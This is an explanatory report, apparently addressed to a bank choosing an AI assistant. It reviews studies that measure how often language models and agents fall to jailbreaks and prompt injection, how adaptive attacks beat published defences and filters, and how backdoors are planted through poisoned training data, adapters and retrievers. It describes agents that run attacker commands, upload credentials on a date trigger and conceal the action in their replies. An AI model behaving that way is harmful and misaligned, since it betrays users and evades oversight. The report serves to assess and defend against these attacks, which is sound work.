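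These figures treat all targets as equally hard, which they rarely are. For example, ten kinds of fraudulent request might have an average success rate of 0.5 per cent. If each works at exactly that rate, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once for about four of the ten. But if one works 5 per cent of the time and the other nine never work, 100 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed for that one and no others. Both cases have the same single-attempt success rate (ASR@1), but ASR@100 is 39 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second.

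Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in a real model. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 2 100 harmful requests under 49 settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The settings differed partly in temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that worked at least once rose with temperature. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to work, while others went from practically no chance of working to a small one, which is enough for someone who can keep trying.

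### Predicting the success of many attempts from a few

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict how an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. It assumes that attack success rates vary across targets according to a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A small α means that many targets have success rates close to zero.

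A target with success rate θ survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>*N*</sup>. Averaging this over the curve gives the share of targets still unbroken, which shrinks as *N*<sup>−α</sup> for large *N*. The share shrinks much more slowly than it would if all targets were equally hard, because the easy ones break early and the hard ones remain. When α is 0.3, for example, halving the unbroken share takes ten times as many attempts.

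The method that worked best for Feng and colleagues in most cases starts from a success rate that testers have already measured at a small number of attempts, *n*:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>

Suppose that, in a test, 100 attempts per target break 20 per cent of targets, and the spread of results gives an α of 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, *n*/*N* is 0.01, and 0.01 to the power 0.3 is about 0.25. The share of targets left unbroken falls from 80 per cent to about a quarter of that, or 20 per cent, so the predicted ASR@10,000 is about 80 per cent.

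The forecast is sensitive to α. It would be 68 per cent with an α of 0.2 and 87 per cent with 0.4. The formula is also an approximation for large numbers of attempts. The invented figures imply a β of about 90, which makes 100 attempts too few for the approximation to be accurate. Solving the Beta model exactly for these figures gives 76 per cent. Feng and colleagues supply a correction for such cases, though the largest β in their experiments was about 16.

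They checked the method on 159 harmful requests, using three ways of attacking, two models and two automated judges, which are programs that decide whether a response counts as a success. To find the true ASR@1,000, they made 10,000 attempts at every request in each of the twelve combinations. They then predicted it from 100 attempts per request. The predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, according to both the abstract and the twelve errors in the paper's table of results. The introduction incorrectly gives 1.25.

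A simpler method was wrong by 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so a request that fails all 100 attempts gets a success rate of zero. By the rule of three, those failures show only that the true rate is probably below 3 per cent.

The experiment also showed that an attack that is more successful on the first attempt can be less successful over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, randomly altering the letters of a request at first worked less often than adding text written by a model trained for the purpose. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead. By 1,000, they had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests, according to one judge, compared with 75 per cent for the trained attacker. A tester who measured only ASR@1 would have wrongly concluded that the trained attacker was the greater threat.

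I would trust the method for modest extrapolation and be wary of it beyond that.

Feng and colleagues checked the predictions only up to 1,000 attempts, on two older AI models, and the Beta curve fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, so a defender relying on them would underestimate the risk. The basic statistical model also implies that every target breaks eventually. That is wrong when ordinary code blocks a request, such as a £5,000 refund when the cap is £50. Feng and colleagues also offer a version in which a fixed share of targets never breaks.

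### When two success rates can be compared

A supplier may tell the bank that its model has an attack success rate of 5 per cent and a competitor's has a rate of 20 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two figures must estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each figure must accurately measure what it is supposed to measure.

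Published research often compares success rates that were measured in different ways. One study reported that its jailbreak method worked on 89 per cent of requests, against 31 per cent for an established rival. But it scored the new method on the most harmful of 392 responses to each request, and the rival on a single response. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

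Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating harmful requests without a jailbreak. With fifty tries per request at high temperature, a Llama 2 model complied at least once with 83 per cent of 160 requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 per cent on that model with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60. The two experiments used different judges, so the results are not exactly comparable, but anyone who proposes an attack should first show that it works better than repeating the request.

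A test can be invalid because of its questions. In that earlier study, ten requests supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the requests with the rules and found only one where complying would clearly be a violation.

Judges make mistakes too, and a comparison between two systems can still be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose that half of the attacks on each system succeed, and that the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, it recognises 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The second system looks worse only because the judge misses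 fewer of the real successes against it and counts more of the failures as successes.

An automated judge may even give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, asked automated judges for repeated verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict agreed. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For one attack, making the judge's verdicts more random cut the rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86 per cent to 32. They used only ten prompts, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but two laboratories could report very different figures for the same attack without either miscalculating.

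The bank can avoid some of this trouble by counting events that need no judge, such as refunds paid by the assistant, which appear in the bank's ledger. It is harder to decide whether a drafted reply revealed too much about another customer. For those cases, the bank would need to check the judge's errors separately for each system it compares.

### Attackers who do not draw from the same pool

All these calculations assume that trials come from a fixed distribution, as if the tester and the attacker drew emails from the same pool. An adaptive attacker violates this assumption. Suppose one wording in a million always works. A tester who draws 299 wordings at random has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, and will almost certainly report no successful attacks. The report will be accurate, because the success rate across the pool is tiny. But a fraudster who discovers the wording can use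 it successfully every time and sell it to others.

Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the test prompts to those the system will receive in use, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the rate of harm in use. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets represent real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

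Forecasts have the same weakness. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict how often rare failures will occur once a model handles far more queries, perhaps billions. The researchers hope that, for many kinds of risk, future queries will resemble past ones. That is reasonable for bank customers who ask about their balance, but fraudsters have a motive to change their wording when the bank improves its defences. Feng and colleagues likewise caution that their α and β describe one set of requests under one method of attack, and may change if either does.

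Adaptation also makes attempts depend on one another. A fraudster who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on his hundredth email than on his first, so 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, with *p* measured on his early attempts, will be too low. Dependence can also help the bank, which might notice the failed attempts and block the sender after ten emails, before the other ninety arrive.

The statistics apply again if a whole campaign counts as one trial, but each trial then takes a lot of expensive work. If ten skilled testers work separately and all fail, the rule for clean trials puts the success rate of such campaigns below 26 per cent, which is a weak assurance. That limit applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, not to someone with a technique that none of the ten knew.

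## Experiments that attack working models and their defences

Few banks could hire enough skilled testers to cover every attack technique. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, finds attackers by holding public competitions with cash prizes. Anyone can enter, and entrants attack models from many developers without knowing which model they are attacking.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the larger competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Prizes totalled $171,800. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and did 44 simulated jobs with imitation tools. One entrant, for example, got a medical assistant to show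 him another patient's records. Automated judges ruled on each claimed success, and government experts heard appeals.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent of attempts. The paper reports an overall rate of 12.7 per cent because it divides the successes by user sessions, and a session could apparently contain several attempts. A supplier could quote either figure for the same events.

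Indirect injections worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest when the aim was a forbidden action, where indirect injections worked in 36.8 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 4.2 per cent. This is a concern for the bank's assistant, which reads mail from strangers and can pay refunds. Entrants chose their own methods, so the comparison was not controlled, but later tests by OpenAI found a similar pattern. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely gave way to direct injection but did so more often when the attack came through a tool or outside content.

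The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour. They ran these against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single query, the attacks produced violations on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models.

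A second competition tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK institute and several AI companies also sponsored this competition, which offered prizes of $40,000, and some of the companies' staff co-wrote the paper.

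Most attacks here counted as successful only if they made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline without knowing why.

The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the concealment rule. The most robust models, including Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts. A fraudulent refund costs the bank the same whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards, so the bank should use the rates of harmful action.

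However, the entrants had advantages a fraudster would lack. They could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. That bound holds for attackers about as skilled as the entrants, but more skilled attackers might succeed more often.

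Entrants' skill varied a great deal. One entrant produced the most versatile attack template, which worked, with small changes, on 21 of the 41 behaviours and nine of the models. Attacks that beat strong models often worked on weaker ones too. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these attacks worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A bank that uses a cheap model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against an expensive one.

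### Defences that had passed their own tests

The competitions mostly tested models as their developers supplied them. Researchers have also published many defences that a system's owner can add, often reporting that almost no attack got through in their tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it was partly testing the industry's own methods.

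Most of the original tests used fixed lists of known attacks. Others used automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence and had little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used attacks that adapted to the defence. In most of their experiments, a program proposed several versions of an attack, scored the system's response to each, and revised the best ones. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

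Some of the 12 defences change only the prompt. One marks off the text that the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences.

Training a model to resist attacks did no better. The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test set. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect models against new ones.

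The adaptive attack also got past four filters that try to spot malicious text, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many real ones.

The remaining defences depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. One, called MELON, runs the model a second time with a different, harmless task. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as the result of an injected instruction and not the user's request. The attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker wasn't told how MELON works, and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it. This supports the British advice against relying on secrets, although keeping MELON's workings secret did stop some attacks.

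These results show that the defences can fail, but they don't establish how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power, and for the filters they also supplied the filter's confidence score after each try, which a fraudster writing to a bank would not see. But they also held a competition with more than 500 human entrants, who had less information and still did better than the automated search. On a selection of cases that both attempted, at least one entrant succeeded in every case, compared with 69 per cent for the automated search.

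Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. A bank might reasonably buy one for that purpose, but it should not accept the seller's figure of 1 per cent as an estimate of how often a determined fraudster would succeed.

### Measuring an attack by the hours it takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses experts' time to measure how hard an attacker has to work. A success rate does not show this. The institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, and its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

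However, the time needed to jailbreak a model rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart that the institute compared. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the first model. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

Two models are too few to show a trend, and the result covers only requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, calls the time needed to jailbreak a model a "pretty rough metric". He gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Between developers, the time for recent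 models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

A bank should therefore not assume that a model that resists a would-be bioterrorist for seven hours will resist a fraudster for as long, or that a more capable model is safer. The institute found, using data from the 2025 competition, that differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to the money and effort companies have put into particular safeguards, such as separate programs that monitor for harmful conversations.

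### What the developers report

Developers now publish some of their own results, usually in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces its main figures on indirect injection. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the previous version, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

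The attacks came from a set that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that the set contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a similar test, also with Gray Swan's help. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

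GPT-5.6 Sol thus scored 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's document and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's. OpenAI used a different selection of 1,810 attacks, which may have been harder, and the model's settings may also have differed. Given this discrepancy, Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent do not show that Astra is four times as easy to attack. The comparison between Astra and Sol is safer, because both scores come from the same test.

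OpenAI's internal test shows a much larger improvement. The share of indirect injections that the model withstood rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79, so failures fell to about an eighteenth of their previous level, compared with about a third in Gray Swan's test. The two tests use different measures, one a rate per query and the other a rate within 15 attempts, but that explains little of the gap. A more likely cause is GPT-Red, the automated attacker in OpenAI's test, which the company also uses to train its models. A model may learn to resist GPT-Red's methods in particular, so Gray Swan's result is the better guide to how Astra would withstand other attackers.

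Results also depend heavily on what the system is doing. The news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent.

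Safeguards made more difference to a later model, Opus 4.8, that worked in a web browser. Attacks succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without them and 0.5 per cent with them, according to another VentureBeat article. A bank that rents a model therefore needs to ask which of the supplier's safeguards come with it, because a published figure may describe a better-protected product.

### An outside study of three Claude models

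Developers choose which tests to publish, so independent studies are valuable even when they are small. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study covers jailbreaks, not injection. Franco used another AI model to disguise 7,826 harmful requests in various ways. Five judge models from different companies then checked each apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed.

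All three models faced two kinds of attack. In one, the attacking model rewrote the request once to make it more persuasive. In the other, called tree search, it tried several versions, kept the most promising and rewrote them, for up to three rounds. Across both kinds, 2.72 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, 5.76 per cent against Opus 4.8, and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. These are rates per attempt, not per message, because a whole search counted as one attempt.

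Fable 5 did well partly because it often gave no answer. It returned text in only 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 91 per cent for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7 and 10.1 per cent. Empty replies do protect against attack, because an attacker cannot use them. But a bank's customers need answers, and Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study cannot show how many harmless requests Fable 5 would leave unanswered.

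The persuasion results are harder to dismiss. A single persuasive rewrite worked on 0.42 per cent of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent against Fable 5.1, and the gap remains when empty replies are excluded. If these results are right, the update made the model easier to attack, and a bank that had tested Fable 5 would have been wrong to rely on that test after switching to Fable 5.1.

However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rate about equally for both kinds of attack, whereas the gap was mainly in persuasion. This is not convincing, because an attack that gets only one try depends most on how well the attacker writes. Franco also says that the gap for tree search disappears among answered requests, but the reported rates are 9.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent for Fable 5.1. Franco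 accepts that the direction of the change is more certain than its size, and that repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

The ranking of the models also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count an attack as a success. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 does best under every rule.

Anthropic describes Fable 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. This does not contradict Franco's result, which came from testing requests for forbidden content, because a model can improve at resisting one kind of attack without improving at the other.

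### Why 0.5 per cent and nearly 100 per cent can both be true

The main studies count different things:

| Study | Who ran or sponsored it | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, competition | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, AI companies | Successes per user session | 12.7% overall |
| The same study, selected attacks | The same | Share of behaviours broken at least once | 20–60% with one query; near 100% with ten for most models |
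| Dziemian and colleagues | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, AI companies | Successes per attempt, usually including concealment | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
| Nasr and colleagues | Researchers at AI companies and universities | Success of adaptive attacks on 12 defences | Above 90% for most |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes for one model, over 7 hours for a later one |
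| Schneier on Security, quoting Anthropic | Anthropic, with Gray Swan | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 2.0% for Opus 5 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, with Gray Swan | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Franco | Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence | Confirmed jailbreaks per attempt, where an attempt may include many prompts | 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 8.19% for Fable 5.1 |

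The lowest rate in the 2026 competition and the near-total failures in the 2025 study come from different models, which explains some of the difference. But results for a single model can also vary widely between tests. Opus 4.5's rate in the competition was 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test of the same model, which used attacks that the company considered very strong. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100.

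Much of the difference comes from which attacks go into the calculation. The competition's rate includes every failed experiment and every beginner's first try. An entrant who fails 199 times before finding an attack that works has a success rate of 0.5 per cent, but can then use that attack again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. A fraudster who buys a finished attack avoids the 199 failures. The low figure is useful for estimating how much work it takes to discover an attack, and the high ones show how often an attack can work once it has been found.

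Repeated attempts account for the rest. The rate after 100 attempts was 63 per cent, but it would have been 99 per cent if the attempts had been independent and all scenarios equally hard.

The competition results were similarly uneven. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 behaviours in the published results. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of working, entrants should have succeeded at least once on about 30 of the behaviours, but they succeeded on only 13. The bank would want to know whether its own assistant's job is more like the 13 or the other 24, which an average success rate does not show.

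### Are models becoming much harder to attack?

There is a good case that models are becoming harder to attack. In the spring of 2025, ten of the attacks selected from the competition were enough to break most models on nearly every behaviour. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's later results, reports that only 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark of 19 scenarios drawn from the same competition, and that the rate was still close to zero after 100 attempts. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the benchmark because its models had become too good at it for the results to be informative.

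Newer tests also show progress. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, and Astra did much better than Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The institute's seven hours matter too, because a defence that an expert can eventually beat can still deter fraudsters, most of whom want money and will look for an easier victim if an attack takes too long.

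Some systems have now reached zero successful attacks in individual tests, contrary to the usual claim that none has. Opus 5 did so in the browser scenarios and Opus 4.6 in the coding test. But by the rule for clean trials, 129 independent scenarios without a successful attack only put the success rate below about 2.3 per cent, and only for attacks like those in the test. Some attacks on Opus 5 also succeeded in Gray Swan's broader test.

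The improvement is also uneven. Franco's results suggest that an update can make things worse. On the test in Anthropic's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, with 20.0 per cent against 20.8. Davies says his team has found more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he thinks developers are far from stopping dedicated attackers.

The best models of 2026 seem much harder to attack with known methods, and a bank choosing a supplier should give this considerable weight. There is less evidence about new methods. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published for Gray Swan's test come from attacks that people had already written. OpenAI's set came from competitions held up to April 2026, about five months before Astra's release, so most of those attacks were presumably aimed at other models. The earlier competition shows that reused attacks can understate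 a model's vulnerability. Only 2.5 per cent of the organisers' selected attacks worked when they reran them on Opus 4.5, yet entrants who could attack the model directly and revise their attempts broke more than a third of its behaviours.

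## Experiments that hide a weakness in data, models or components

The attackers in these experiments all started with a finished model. An attacker who gains access earlier, while a developer is still collecting data or training the model, can plant a backdoor before the bank has chosen a supplier. The bank's testers would then probably see the assistant behave normally, because they wouldn't know the trigger that activates the backdoor.

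Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by accident. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a million test emails, each trying a different one, would cover only a millionth of them. Some triggers, such as a future date, will not occur on their own during the test. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that nearly always behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. In the main test, the agents misbehaved on at most 0.6 per cent of requests with earlier dates, so a bank that sent one of these agents a few dozen emails in 2025 would probably have seen nothing wrong unless a tester had set the clock forward.

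### How many poisoned documents are enough

Developers train models on web pages, which anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to write more of it.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure without further training.

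The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

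The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make the bank's assistant pay refunds. The leading commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they trained a model with a similar backdoor on more clean text, the backdoor weakened. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data. It thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

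### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers tested a backdoor much closer to what a bank fears, one that made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could only add documents to the web text used for pretraining. The team then trained the poisoned models into agents using only clean data.

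When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of triggered requests. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for the one with 0.6 billion, so larger models were more vulnerable to the same proportion of poisoned text. The poisoned models almost never issued the command on ordinary requests, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

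The trigger in those results was any file path containing a particular company's name. Staff at that company would supply it as they worked, so the attacker would not have to send them anything. A rare string of characters, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, worked for only 10.5 per cent of requests on the largest model.

The wording of the poison mattered too. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations in which an agent obeyed it, at 92.7 per cent against 3.2 per cent. Ordinary prose is also harder for developers to spot when they filter their training data.

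However, 0.1 per cent of the text came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4 per cent, in a single training run that used the weaker trigger. A run with 50,000 gave 0.8 per cent, so chance affected both results. Counting documents also exaggerates the difference between the two studies, because Hu and colleagues wrote much shorter ones. Their 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, and the 250 in the earlier study contained about 420,000. Roughly the same amount of text reliably made raw models produce gibberish, but seldom made a finished agent produce a harmful command. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be applied to harmful actions. No number is yet known to be too small, because Hu and colleagues did not try the stronger trigger with fewer documents.

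### Models and add-ons from a dishonest publisher

An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training. Pallakonda and colleagues at the company Armada played this attacker, using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained adapters, small add-on files that change how an existing model behaves, on pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the date was 2026 and the agent made an extra tool call that uploaded the user's passwords or other credentials.

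The finished agents made the malicious call in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, usually alongside the call the user wanted. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the malicious call, because the replies in the training conversations hadn't mentioned it either. On 18 standard benchmarks, these agents scored about the same as agents trained only on the clean conversations.

Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the training 161 times with different mixtures of poisoned and clean examples, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended partly on chance, and four runs on the same mixture produced success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the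 backdoored models also made the malicious call on ordinary requests, which would help a tester notice the backdoor.

A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence should consider who could supply a thousand such examples. A fraudster can send a thousand emails, but this attack also requires writing the agent's replies. That would take an employee, a contractor or someone who has broken into the bank's records.

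*SilentCall* tested one trigger and one malicious call, but other experiments have also succeeded. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the attacker again supplied fine-tuned agents, but used combinations of ordinary words as triggers. The triggers worked more than 94 per cent of the time on every model tested, and the models' benchmark scores fell by less than 1 per cent.

Microsoft (2026) warns that an attacker can also put conventional malware into a model file or its accompanying data, so that loading the model runs the malware on the bank's computer. The attack needs no prompt or trigger, so it could succeed before the first test. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence, but they do not find a backdoor in the model's weights, which are only numbers.

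### Retrieved documents and memory

Attackers can plant a weakness in the text a model uses without changing the model itself. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists earlier experiments that compromised agents through their document collections and stores of past experience. Hu and colleagues treat such attacks as beyond the reach of an ordinary web user, because the attacker has to change something after the model's initial training. That is too optimistic for the bank's assistant, because strangers can get text into its records and memory.

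*Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's memory to take effect later. In the vulnerable models, successful attacks coincided with unusually high attention to the planted text. Attention determines how much each part of the input affects the output. A monitor could in principle use this signal to block a suspicious note before the agent saves it, but it would need access to the model's internal calculations, which a bank renting a model does not have. The researchers left building such a monitor to future work.

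The retriever, the component that chooses which documents the model receives, can also have a backdoor. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker supplied a retriever that worked normally unless the query contained a trigger. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the retriever on 27,500 clean examples, and by deleting 30 per cent of its weights before retraining. Neither method eliminated the difference between its results on ordinary and triggered queries. They also tried planting a second backdoor over the first and then erasing it, but this erased only the second. A bank could therefore buy an uncompromised model, connect it to a compromised retriever, and find that retraining does not repair the retriever.

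### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the model approves the loan, and it could sell this service to applicants.

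"Undetectable" has two meanings in the paper. In the weaker, black-box sense, a backdoor is undetectable to a bank that can send the model as many applications as it likes but cannot look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They use digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the application contains a valid signature, and behaves like the original if it doesn't. Finding even one application on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature.

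In the stronger, white-box sense, the bank cannot tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even if the bank also has the training data and every number in the model. The dishonest company trains the model correctly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this tampering is undetectable for two simple kinds of model, assuming that certain mathematical problems, some of them used in modern cryptography, are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

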